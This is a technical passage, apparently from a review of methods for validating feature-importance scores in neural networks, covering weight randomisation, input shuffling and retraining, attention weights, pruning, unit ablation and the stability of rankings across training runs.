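Another kind of test changes the network instead of its inputs. Ismail and colleagues note that *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) measured how attributions change when a model's weights or labels are random. If an explanation stays the same after random numbers replace the trained weights, it cannot describe what the network learned in those weights.

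How some scores would do on the test follows from algebra. Randomising the recurrent and output weights ruins a network's predictions but leaves every column norm unchanged, so the column norm fails this part of the test, although randomising the input weights does change it. If the inputs to a one-step network are independent of the backpropagated signal, their Fisher ranking depends only on the size of the inputs, so it is the same for any weights. Gradients depend on every weight matrix and generally pass.

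Passing a test of whether scores change with the network's weights proves little, because the product of all the weights would also pass. The gradients of the linear unit that keeps 95% of its value change with its weights too, yet they rank noise above the block it relies on.

Failing the test can also be misleading when the explanation is a map over time. In an untrained LSTM with small weights and zero biases, the forget gates are close to 0.5, so about a thousandth of the gradient is left after ten steps. If a trained LSTM also retains only the latest steps, the two maps will look alike even though both are accurate. Comparing how the maps rank the variables at the same step avoids this problem.

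Chance agreement is also common when there are few inputs. The rank correlation between two random orderings has a standard deviation of 0.25 for 17 unrelated inputs, the number in the Ajichay model, and 0.5 for five weather variables. A correlation of 0.4 with one randomised network is therefore unremarkable, and the test needs many random networks to be informative.

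## Removing inputs and retraining the network

Removing inputs and measuring how much worse the predictions become tests an importance ranking more directly than randomising the weights does. The result depends on how the analyst removes the inputs, because some methods test the trained network and others test a new one.

### What each removal test measures

Shuffling an input or masking it with a constant, such as its mean, while keeping the weights fixed measures how much the network relies on that input. Retraining without the input measures how necessary it is. An analyst can also retrain on only the top-ranked inputs and compare the new error with the original to see whether the ranking is useful for selecting inputs.

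These tests can disagree even when the network predicts the target exactly. Suppose rain gauges A and B always give the same reading $r$, and gauge C gives an independent reading $s$, where $r$ and $s$ each have variance 1. The target is $r + 0.4s$, and the network computes $\tfrac12 x_A + \tfrac12 x_B + 0.4x_C$.

| Rise in squared error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, weights fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
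| Masked with the mean, weights fixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Retrained without the input | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Shuffling and masking rank A and B above C, which is correct for this network. But a network retrained on A and B alone has an error of 0.16, while one retrained on A and C has no error. A ranking that correctly explains a network can therefore fail the selection test. The ranking A, C, B passes it, even though the network relies on B exactly as much as on A.

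With time series, the analyst must also decide how much of a series to replace at once. Suppose a network predicts the change in temperature since yesterday, and temperatures on successive days have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Shuffling only yesterday's value raises the squared error by 2, because it creates large jumps from one day to the next. Replacing both days with a pair from another example raises the error by 0.2.

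Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, replace a variable's whole series, or a continuous window of it, with the same stretch from another example. Their method finds the window that matters by excluding the longest early and late stretches that contribute almost nothing to the variable's importance. It then shuffles the values inside the remaining window to test whether the model uses their order or only their overall level.

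The researchers tested the method on 100 models that they wrote as formulas. In each model, five of the ten series determined the target, and the other five only added some noise to the model's output. Replacing windows found 93% of the relevant series, and 3.7% of the series it reported were irrelevant. Shuffling each time step separately found 84% of the relevant series, and 16% of the series it reported were irrelevant.

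### A learned gate that ranked the most necessary feature last

*Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned importance score with retraining. The study is relevant to any method that reads importance from multipliers learned during training, although its network is not recurrent. The researchers simulated electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity from the scalp and trained networks to infer four parameters of the simulator, such as the strength of connections between groups of neurons. The networks received seven summary statistics of the signal at each of five electrodes.

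A small additional network produced a gate $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature and multiplied the standardised feature $z_i$ by it. One version set each gate independently with a sigmoid function, and the other used a softmax function so that the seven gates added up to 1. The gates changed from example to example, unlike the fixed factor for each input in Chan and colleagues' weight profile. The importance score was the average of $|z_i|\,\alpha_i$.

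As their benchmark, Deshmukh and colleagues retrained the network without each feature in turn and recorded the average fall in $R^2$ over the four parameters, where $R^2$ is the share of variance the predictions explain. The table gives means over nine random seeds.

| Feature | Fall in $R^2$ when retrained without it | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
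| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

Removing total signal power hurt performance far more than removing any other feature, yet the sigmoid gate ranked it last and the softmax gate ranked it next to last. The average rank correlation between gate scores and retraining results was −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate. Without power, both correlations were −0.41. Poor accuracy does not explain the disagreement, since $R^2$ was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate. The correlation was negative for every seed, but all the seeds used the same simulator and set of features, so this is a single case.

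Part of the negative correlation comes from the factor $|z_i|$ in the score. The average absolute value of a standardised feature depends on the shape of its distribution. If the softmax gate gave every feature the same weight, 1/7, a normally distributed feature would score 0.114 and an evenly spread one 0.124. Five of the seven softmax scores lie between 0.123 and 0.132, and features with occasional extreme values would score lower. The softmax ranking may therefore reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the gate. Deshmukh and colleagues found weaker correlations of −0.30 and −0.21 when they used the gate weights alone, but both were still significantly below zero.

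The gate weights are hard to interpret even without that factor, because later layers can undo a gate's scale. Each gate also depends on all seven features, so the gate on one feature, such as skewness, can carry information about another, such as signal power.

The retraining benchmark has its own limitation, because it measures whether a network needs an input, while the gate might track whether the trained network relies on it. Hjorth mobility and dominant frequency both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so a network retrained without one can partly replace it with the other, even though the gated network could rely on both. Total power is the only one of the seven features that changes when the whole signal becomes larger or smaller, so the other six cannot easily replace it.

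Deshmukh and colleagues' 90 training runs consist of three gating configurations and seven removals, with nine seeds each, so they removed features from only one configuration, apparently the one without a gate. They did not shuffle or mask features in the gated networks either, although doing so would have measured reliance directly without retraining.

The retraining results do show, however, that the gate's ranking is misleading for total power. Networks retrained without power reached an $R^2$ of about 0.58. If that is close to the best attainable without power, shuffling power in the sigmoid-gated network should lower its $R^2$ from 0.79 to about 0.58 or less, because shuffled values contain no information about the true ones. The gated network therefore almost certainly relies heavily on the feature its gate ranks last. The study does not show which ranking better describes the gated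 network's reliance on the other six features. Three of them differ by only 0.001 in the retraining test, so even their order in that test is uncertain.

Learned selection can work in other settings. Deshmukh and colleagues cite TabNet, a network for tabular data whose learned masks identified the relevant features in simulated data. They also cite a comparison on census data in which learned masks and attention scores agreed poorly with Shapley-based scores.

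### The dispute over attention weights

The closest parallel in recurrent networks is a dispute about attention. An LSTM with attention bases its output on a weighted average of its hidden states, $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where the weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to 1. Text classifiers of this kind have one hidden state per word, and researchers often displayed the weights as a map of which words mattered.

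Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights of bidirectional LSTMs with gradients and with the change in output when they left out one word at a time. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.3 with the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts, both were below 0.15. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

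The encoder matters because a recurrent hidden state contains information about other words. Suppose $h_t = x_t + 0.9h_{t-1}$ and all the attention is on the last hidden state. Every earlier word has an attention weight of zero, yet the word ten steps back still has 35% as much effect on the output as the last word. The weights correctly describe how the network combines hidden states, but not how it uses words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was why attention disagreed with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They acknowledged that neither of those measures is ground truth, but the two usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

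Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They could also usually find a very different set of weights that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that neither set could be said to explain the output.

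Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to that paper in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had constructed a separate alternative for each text without showing that any trained network would produce it, and a second explanation can exist without making the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTM with equal attention on every word to test whether learned attention is necessary. They also trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and combines the words using attention weights taken from elsewhere. One set of weights came from an adversary, an LSTM trained to match the original LSTM's predictions with very different attention. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Two of the tasks use hospital records and two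 use film reviews.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal attention | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
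| Simple network, the adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Learned attention barely helped on the short reviews, and on two news-classification tasks equal attention scored within 0.01 of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter left the news tasks out of their later experiments because a task that does not require learned attention is a poor test of whether attention can explain anything. In the simple network, the LSTM's attention weights did better than the network's own on all four tasks, so they clearly contain information about which words are useful.

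But this tests usefulness, much like retraining on top-ranked inputs. A map can help a second network without describing how the first one works. On the long reviews, the adversary classified about as well as the original LSTM, with an F1 score of 0.905, but its attention was a poor guide for the simple network, so accurate predictions do not guarantee a useful map. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may offer a plausible explanation, but that researchers looking for the one faithful account of a model should be cautious.

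Other findings also do not support attention as a general measure of importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), cited by Deshmukh and colleagues, found that attention weights sometimes tracked the effects of inputs, but too inconsistently to be reliable. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether showing people a model's attention increased their trust in the model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even on those tasks. However, their experiments measured effects on people, so they do not settle whether attention weights correctly describe a network.

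### Retraining on the top-ranked variables

In *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) tried to avoid the mixing problem by giving each variable its own set of hidden units in the LSTM. In IMV-Tensor, one version of the network, those units receive only that variable's series, and attention combines information across variables only for the prediction. In IMV-Full, the gates still use every variable. Training produces one importance score per variable, based on how much attention the variable receives and how well its units predict the target.

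To test the scores, Guo and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of the variables and retrained the network. For comparison, they also chose half the variables by their correlation with the target. The table gives root mean squared errors averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Network | All variables | Top half by learned importance | Top half by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Beijing | IMV-Tensor | 24.29 | 24.12 | 24.84 |
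| | IMV-Full | 24.47 | 24.32 | 25.14 |
| Solar power output | IMV-Tensor | 156.32 | 157.64 | 161.98 |
| | IMV-Full | 157.32 | 162.14 | 165.04 |
| Indoor temperature | IMV-Tensor | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| | IMV-Full | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Networks retrained on the inputs chosen by the learned ranking lost little or no accuracy and did better every time than those retrained on inputs chosen by correlation, which is good evidence that the ranking can select variables. For IMV-Tensor, the advantage over correlation was about 3% on the first two tasks and nearly 50% on indoor temperature.

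The test would be more convincing if it also included random halves of the variables, because if many of the variables overlap, almost any half might do nearly as well as all of them. The test also cannot show whether the variables within each half are ranked correctly. Because it uses a newly trained network, it does not measure how much the original network relied on each variable.

The same test gave mixed results for RETAIN, an older attention-based network. Keeping only the top-ranked half of its variables raised its error on air pollution from 31.12 to 49.25, so the discarded half must have included useful variables. On solar power, its error fell from 250.69 to 226.38. Discarding variables can improve a network that uses them poorly, which is another reason not to treat the error after selection as a measure of how well a ranking explains the original network.

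Sood and Craven did include random sets when they analysed an LSTM that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The network reads 76 features over the first 48 hours of each stay. They replaced patients' series with those of other patients and found 31 features to be important, mostly in the later part of the 48 hours. They then removed the other features, set the values outside the important windows to zero and retrained the network.

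The retrained network had an AUROC of 0.836, almost the same as the original's 0.838. Twenty networks retrained on 31 random features with random windows averaged 0.801, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the selected set was clearly better than a typical random set. But the networks retrained on random sets kept almost nine-tenths of the original network's advantage over chance (0.5), which makes 0.836 much weaker evidence for the ranking than it would seem without this comparison.

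The random sets also differed from the selected set in both features and time windows, since both were chosen at random. Data from the most recent hours probably best predict whether a patient will survive, and many random windows would have left those hours out. Testing random features with late windows would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right features.

### Impossible inputs

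The main objection to shuffling is that it creates inputs that could never occur. For example, the intensive-care data include a separate yes-or-no feature for each score on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness. Shuffling one of these features alone can give a patient two different scores at the same moment, or none.

One partial solution is to shuffle related variables together. Oh, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Relaxed Parameter Sharing* with a variant of the LSTM trained on the same kind of intensive-care data. They grouped variables with a correlation above 0.95 and shuffled each group in blocks of 12 hours. For predicting death in hospital, respiratory rate was the most important feature at first, and temperature became more important later.

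A cut-off of 0.95 still leaves many impossible combinations. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, ordinary shuffling overrated two inputs whose correlation was only 0.9. The cut-off also would not group different scores on one coma scale, which are negatively correlated because a patient can have only one of them at a time. Grouping variables by what they mean would work better here than using a correlation threshold. Grouping also changes the result from reliance on each variable to reliance on the group.

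If shuffling each variable separately makes the network's predictions much worse but shuffling the group together makes them only slightly worse, as with the two days of temperature, the separate scores mostly reflect the mismatch that separate shuffling creates between the variables. Conditional shuffling would keep the values plausible, but Sood and Craven note that the distributions it requires are hard to estimate for time series.

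### A different model

Retraining without a variable avoids impossible inputs but produces a different model, which may compensate for the missing variable in ways the original never used. If the error doesn't change, the original may still have relied on that variable. A clear rise in error can be strong evidence that it did, as with total signal power.

Random variation between training runs makes small effects hard to measure. In the EEG study, removing dominant frequency lowered $R^2$ by 0.012 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016 between seeds. If the differences were normally distributed, $R^2$ would rise rather than fall in nearly a quarter of paired runs. This variation may help explain why retraining LSTMs without each series did no better than chance in Tank and colleagues' experiments.

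Repeating the training reduces the noise but takes time. The EEG networks took about three minutes each, so 63 removal runs were practical. Removing each of the 76 intensive-care features one at a time, with nine seeds, would take 684 runs. Removing every pair, which can reveal that two variables substitute for each other, would take 25,650 runs. Shuffling needs no retraining, so an analyst can test every feature that way and retrain only for the few variables or groups whose necessity matters.

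## Removing weights, units and gates

The weight scores that rank inputs can also rank parts of the network. In an LSTM with $p$ inputs and $m$ units, each unit has $4(p+m)$ incoming weights, and its simplest score is the sum of their absolute values. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes the same rule for filters, the units of an image network. Summing over $W^f$ and $U^f$ instead scores the forget gate, and summing over all the matrices scores the layer.

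Ranking units by the size of their incoming weights ignores how the network uses their outputs. A unit with large incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero would rank high, but deleting it would change nothing. Researchers therefore test such rankings by deleting parts of the network and measuring the change in error or output. As with inputs, deleting a part while keeping the other weights fixed measures how much the trained network relies on it, and retraining without it measures how necessary it is.

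The result also depends on what replaces the deleted part. Setting all of a forget gate's weights to zero fixes the gate at $\sigma(b^f)$ rather than removing it. If $b^f = 0$, the gate keeps half the cell state at each step and about a thousandth of it after ten steps. If $b^f = 3$, it keeps 62% after ten steps. The same deletion could therefore ruin one network and barely affect another. Fixing the gate at its average value would better test whether its response to the input matters. However, fixing a unit at its average can do more damage than fixing it at zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found for units in image classifiers.

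### How well scores predict the damage

*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (Senthil and Chaudhuri, 2026) compared several scores on 24 simple recurrent networks, three for each of eight memory and decision tasks. Each network had 512 tanh units and 261,632 recurrent weights. Between 10% and 80% of these weights were deleted at once, without retraining, and performance was measured as the accuracy after deletion divided by the accuracy before.

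Their own score multiplies the size of a weight by a measure of how differently the two units it connects behave when noise disturbs the network:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} |w_{ij}|\,\operatorname{Var}(x_i - x_j) & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0,\\ |w_{ij}|\,\operatorname{Var}(x_i + x_j) & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0.\end{cases}$$

If two units with a positive connection fluctuate together, they probably share information by other routes too, so the score treats their direct connection as redundant.

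Senthil and Chaudhuri used each score in two ways. In the first, they deleted the lowest-scoring weights and left the rest unchanged. In the second, they kept each weight with a probability proportional to its score and divided the weights they kept by that probability. For example, a weight of 0.2 that had a 25% chance of being kept would become 0.8. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over all levels of deletion. Guessing would score about 0.1.

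| Score | Survivors unchanged | Survivors strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-based | 0.748 | 0.862 |
| Magnitude | 0.688 | 0.856 |
| None (random deletion) | 0.093 | 0.652 |

In the first column, which compares the rankings directly, magnitude does far better than chance, and the noise-based score improves on magnitude by 0.060 and does better on all eight tasks. The second column shows that the damage also depends on what happens to the remaining weights. Random deletion with strengthening preserves almost as much accuracy as deletion by magnitude without it. Much of the harm from random deletion must therefore come from the loss of total input to the units, which the remaining weights can replace, and not from the loss of particular connections. Strengthening does not always help, though. When Senthil and Chaudhuri deleted the smallest weights and multiplied all the others by the same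 factor to make up for the lower density, the score fell from 0.688 to 0.081.

Senthil and Chaudhuri also tested a second-order score adapted from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor to Optimal Brain Damage that adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for each deletion. It scored 0.799, which is 0.111 above plain magnitude, but the adjustment may account for part of that lead. They estimated the curvature only once and acknowledge that repeated estimates might improve the method. Magnitude may also have been at a disadvantage because they trained the networks without weight decay, which tends to shrink weights that contribute little.

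Their comparison did not include a gradient score. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) compared first- and second-order scores with magnitude and found that magnitude worked best. One reason the more sophisticated scores can do worse is that they rely on assumptions that deletion violates. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists the assumptions behind second-order scores, including a negligible gradient, a small change to the weights and constant curvature along that change. Suppose a network computes $\tanh(4x)$, $x$ is always −1 or 1, and the target equals the output. The unit is saturated, so the loss is almost flat around the weight of 4, and the Optimal Brain Damage saliency is about 0.00001. Deleting the weight, however, raises half the squared error from 0 to about 0.5.

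If the curvature were the same for every weight, saliency would be proportional to the squared weight, and the second-order ranking would match the ranking by magnitude. For networks that have not finished training, *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) puts the gradient term back into the saliency. It also investigates keeping each pruning step small enough for the approximation to hold.

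Retraining can restore the accuracy a network loses when weights are deleted. *Experiments on Properties of Hidden Structures of Sparse Neural Networks* (2021) pruned networks trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. After all the weights between hidden units were removed, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler gated design, regained their original accuracy with one further pass through the data, but simple recurrent networks never recovered. The equations suggest that this is because an LSTM without its recurrent matrices still carries $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ from one step to the next, whereas a simple recurrent network has no other memory. The recurrent matrices were therefore unnecessary for the LSTM on this task, although the original LSTM may have relied on them heavily.

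### Harmless deletions

Removing part of a network can leave its output unchanged even though the network uses that part. Suppose the output is the larger of two identical units whose values are never negative. Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other supplies the same value, but removing both makes the output zero. If the output were the average of the two units, the network would make the same predictions, but removing either unit would halve them.

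A large effect from removing a unit can also mislead. If the two units are identical and the output includes $5(h_1 - h_2)$, that term is always zero. Removing one unit could ruin the predictions, even though removing both would leave them intact. Testing all pairs of units would reveal both cases, but a network of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and three or more units can also substitute for one another.

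Redundancy explains part of the benefit of random survival in Senthil and Chaudhuri's experiment. If many connections serve the same function, each one gets a low score, and a strict cut-off can delete them all. Random selection is likely to keep a few, and strengthening those few compensates for the loss of the rest.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that training with dropout can lead a network to store the same information in several places, which protects it against the loss of units. They tested this on feed-forward networks trained to memorise random labels for handwritten digits. These networks kept almost all their training accuracy until the share of deleted units passed the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, they were much more sensitive to deletion than networks trained on the true labels.

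Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found both a concentrated and a distributed memory for grammatical number in one recurrent network. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and predicted the next word of a text, so it had to remember whether the subject was singular or plural to choose between "greet" and "greets". When Lakretz and colleagues fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn, only two of these deletions consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the hardest sentences.

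| Sentences | Intact accuracy (%) | Unit 776 deleted | Unit 988 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets…" | 100 | Falls by less than 10 | Falls by less than 10 |
| "The boys near the car greet…" | 92.0 | 48.0 | Falls by less than 10 |
| "The boy near the cars greets…" | 87.2 | Falls by less than 10 | 54.2 |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | Falls by less than 10 |

In the network Lakretz and colleagues studied, unit 776 stores plural subjects and unit 988 singular ones. Each unit's input gate opens for the matching kind of subject, and its forget gate then keeps the value until the verb. On simple sentences, deleting any single unit did little harm, even though the network still needed the subject's number, because other units also carry it there. A linear classifier could read the number from the rest of the network for several words, until another noun arrived. That shows only that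 the information was present, but the study also identified ten units whose output weights separate singular from plural verbs, which is better evidence that the network uses this information.

A unit's measured importance depends on the test sentences. A ranking based on average damage over natural sentences would put unit 988 well below unit 776. Yet without unit 988, the network's accuracy on verb number is close to chance when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb.

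### Selective units

Researchers often pick out units that respond strongly to one kind of input, on the assumption that these units matter most. Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption in feed-forward and convolutional image classifiers. They measured selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's mean activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

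A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much deleting it raised the loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for networks that classified handwritten digits and −0.428 for networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Selectivity was also uncorrelated with a filter's summed absolute weights in one network and negatively correlated with them in another, so ranking by weights and ranking by selectivity would pick out different units.

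*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. For example, deleting a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognizing classes related to beds. With 1,000 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Gains in other classes can also offset the loss. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) deleted 10% or 25% of the filters in single layers of an image classifier and found that accuracy on some classes improved.

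The two results are compatible, because one concerns average damage and the other damage to particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that experiments deleting one unit at a time gave conflicting results, and that deleting many units in succession suggested selectivity was beneficial where single deletions had not. It also notes that deleting units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Answering that question requires training networks that are discouraged from forming such units.

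### Working memory and protected weights

Continual learning tests importance scores differently, by using a penalty to protect the high-scoring weights and then measuring how well the network performs on all its tasks. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* linked high Fisher scores to demands on working memory, rather than to sequence length alone, and measured how these demands affect the protection. The table compares elastic weight consolidation, which uses Fisher scores, with a hypernetwork, a second network that generates separate weights for each task.

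| What the network must do | Final accuracy, Fisher-based penalty (%) | Final accuracy, hypernetwork (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a 5-step pattern in a new order | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| The same, with the input padded to 25 steps | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Combine a pattern with one reordered copy | 95.5 | 99.8 |
| Combine a pattern with five reordered copies | 81.8 | 93.9 |

Making the input five times as long lowered the Fisher-based method's performance by less than one percentage point, while going from one reordered copy to five lowered it by 13.7 points. The hypernetwork's performance also fell, by 5.9 points, so part of the decline came from the difficulty of the task.

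The paper's explanation starts from linear recurrent networks. All the tasks share one set of recurrent weights and so one hidden state. If the tasks have nothing in common, the network avoids interference by storing each task's information in its own set of directions in the hidden state, at right angles to those of the other tasks. Each additional direction further constrains the recurrent weights. For instance, if each task needs 40 directions, a hidden state with 256 units has room for only six tasks. A longer pattern takes more directions to store, but padding the input adds none because it only makes the network use the same weights more often.

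As constraints accumulate, more weights score high and the penalty leaves less freedom to learn new tasks. With five reordered copies, the Fisher-based penalty averaged only 87.4% accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, before any forgetting could occur, while the hypernetwork reached 95.7%.

LSTMs that read sequences of pen strokes behaved similarly. When each sequence contained one handwritten digit, the Fisher-based method, Synaptic Intelligence and the hypernetwork all scored above 97%. With four digits per sequence, they scored 73.2%, 69.6% and 94.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. High importance scores throughout the recurrent matrix can therefore mean that the task leaves the weights little room to change, but they do not show how much damage deleting any one weight would do.

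Liu and colleagues compared parameter scores by measuring forgetting in the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on seven tasks in succession. The model's average final score was 42.0 when their relevance scores determined how far each weight could move, 36.5 with no protection and 22.7 with elastic weight consolidation. They attribute the last result to poor estimates of the Fisher scores. But with elastic weight consolidation the model scored zero on the seventh task, and there was no later task to make it forget. This suggests that the penalty was too strong, at least for that task, which would limit learning even if the Fisher scores were accurate.

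Even if a score prevented forgetting, that would not show that it predicts the effects of deleting weights. A weight of exactly zero may need protection from change, although deleting it has no effect.

### Comparing whole layers

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality*, used Fisher scores to assess how much recurrent weights matter in spiking networks, whose units send a pulse when their accumulated input passes a threshold. They added up the scores in each weight matrix and divided by the network's total, so the shares always summed to 1. The recurrent matrices had shares comparable to those of the matrices between layers. The matrices between layers had smaller shares than in a network without recurrent weights, and Lin and colleagues concluded that importance had moved from these matrices to the recurrent ones.

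Dividing by the total could produce that pattern by itself. Suppose three matrices in a network without recurrence have Fisher totals of 2, 4 and 6, giving them shares of 17%, 33% and 50%. If two recurrent matrices with totals of 2 and 4 are added and the original totals stay the same, the original shares still fall to 11%, 22% and 33%. Only the unnormalised totals could show whether the original weights had become less important.

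The matrices also differed in size. With hidden layers of 120 and 84 units, the first recurrent matrix had 14,400 weights and the matrix between the two layers had 10,080. If their Fisher totals were equal, the average score would therefore be 30% lower for the recurrent weights.

Lin and colleagues' accuracy results give a rough test of whether recurrent weights are necessary. They calculated the Fisher shares on handwritten digits recorded by a motion-sensitive camera. With ordinary backpropagation through time, accuracy on these digits was 97.1% without recurrent weights and 97.8% with them. With DECOLLE, a training method that uses a separate error signal in each layer, it was 93.6% without them and 90.5% with them. The recurrent weights were therefore hardly necessary for accuracy on this task, despite their large Fisher shares.

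Recurrent weights mattered much more when Lin and colleagues altered the inputs slightly to fool the networks. At one strength of attack, the networks trained by backpropagation were 58.7% accurate with recurrent weights and 4.3% accurate without them. These results do not show how much the recurrent networks relied on those weights for ordinary digits, because Lin and colleagues compared separately trained networks and did not delete recurrent weights from a trained one.

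## Agreement across training runs and in applied studies

Researchers in applied studies rarely know which inputs a network relies on, but they can check whether a ranking stays the same when they retrain the network and whether different methods give the same ranking. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a method can be wrong in the same way every time.

### Ranking the inputs of 500 networks

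In *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021) measured how much weight-based rankings change between networks. For each of eight simulated and four real datasets, they trained 500 feed-forward networks with 3 to 12 hidden units and random starting weights. They then ranked each network's inputs by Garson's method, Olden's method and three others.

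Their remedy for disagreement is a vote. Each network votes for the position in which it ranks an input, and the position with the most votes becomes the input's final one. The input's *confidence* is the share of networks that voted for that position:

$$\text{confidence}_j = \frac{\max_k\,(\text{votes for input } j \text{ in position } k)}{\text{number of networks}} .$$

If three of five networks rank an input first and two rank it second, its confidence is 0.6. With eight inputs and many networks, the confidence would be close to 1/8 if the rankings were random.

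Garson's, Olden's and Yoon's methods were more stable than the others on the simulated data, but all three were considerably less stable on the real data. Yoon's method divides every Olden score by the same number, the sum of the scores' absolute values, so the two methods always give the same ranking and their similar stability counts as a single finding.

Confidence does not measure how far an input moves in the ranking. An input that alternates between first and second place has a confidence of 0.5, and so does one that alternates between first and last. The vote also mixes two sources of variation, because the 500 networks differed in both size and starting weights.

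Luíza da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão* (2021), extended the tests to 16 real datasets and 44 network architectures. Stability depended significantly on the training settings and the scoring method. The thesis also combines three of the weight-based methods with ReliefF, which scores inputs from the data without using a network, and reports that the combinations were more effective. The combined scores should vary less between networks, whatever the networks have learned, because the ReliefF part is the same for all of them. This also makes the ranking less specific to the network it is supposed to explain.

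### Attributions also vary between runs

Importance scores that aren't based on weights can also be unstable across training runs. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) ranked 47 inputs by Shapley-based scores and compared every pair of 20 training runs. It measured overlap between the top five inputs of two runs as the number of inputs in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share three inputs would score 0.43. The overlap averaged 0.38 for a plain feed-forward network. It was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree ensemble.

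How stable a ranking appears depends on the stability measure. Over all 47 inputs, a linear model had the most stable ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.917, while the tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79. The ensembles gave many inputs scores close to zero, and the order of those inputs changed from run to run. Someone who only needs the leading inputs can ignore these changes.

Importance rankings can also be consistent between training runs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), feed-forward networks trained on data from elite football had an average rank correlation of 0.909 between runs. A single network's ranking is therefore not always a matter of chance, but an analyst has to train more than one network to check.

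For recurrent networks, the most direct evidence comes from education research. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) varied the random seed of a bidirectional LSTM and, separately, the seed of the method that explained it. The importance scores varied widely with the network's seed but much less with the explainer's, which had almost no effect on two of the four courses. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the trained networks, so computing the scores more precisely would not have removed it.

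### Different weights, similar behaviour

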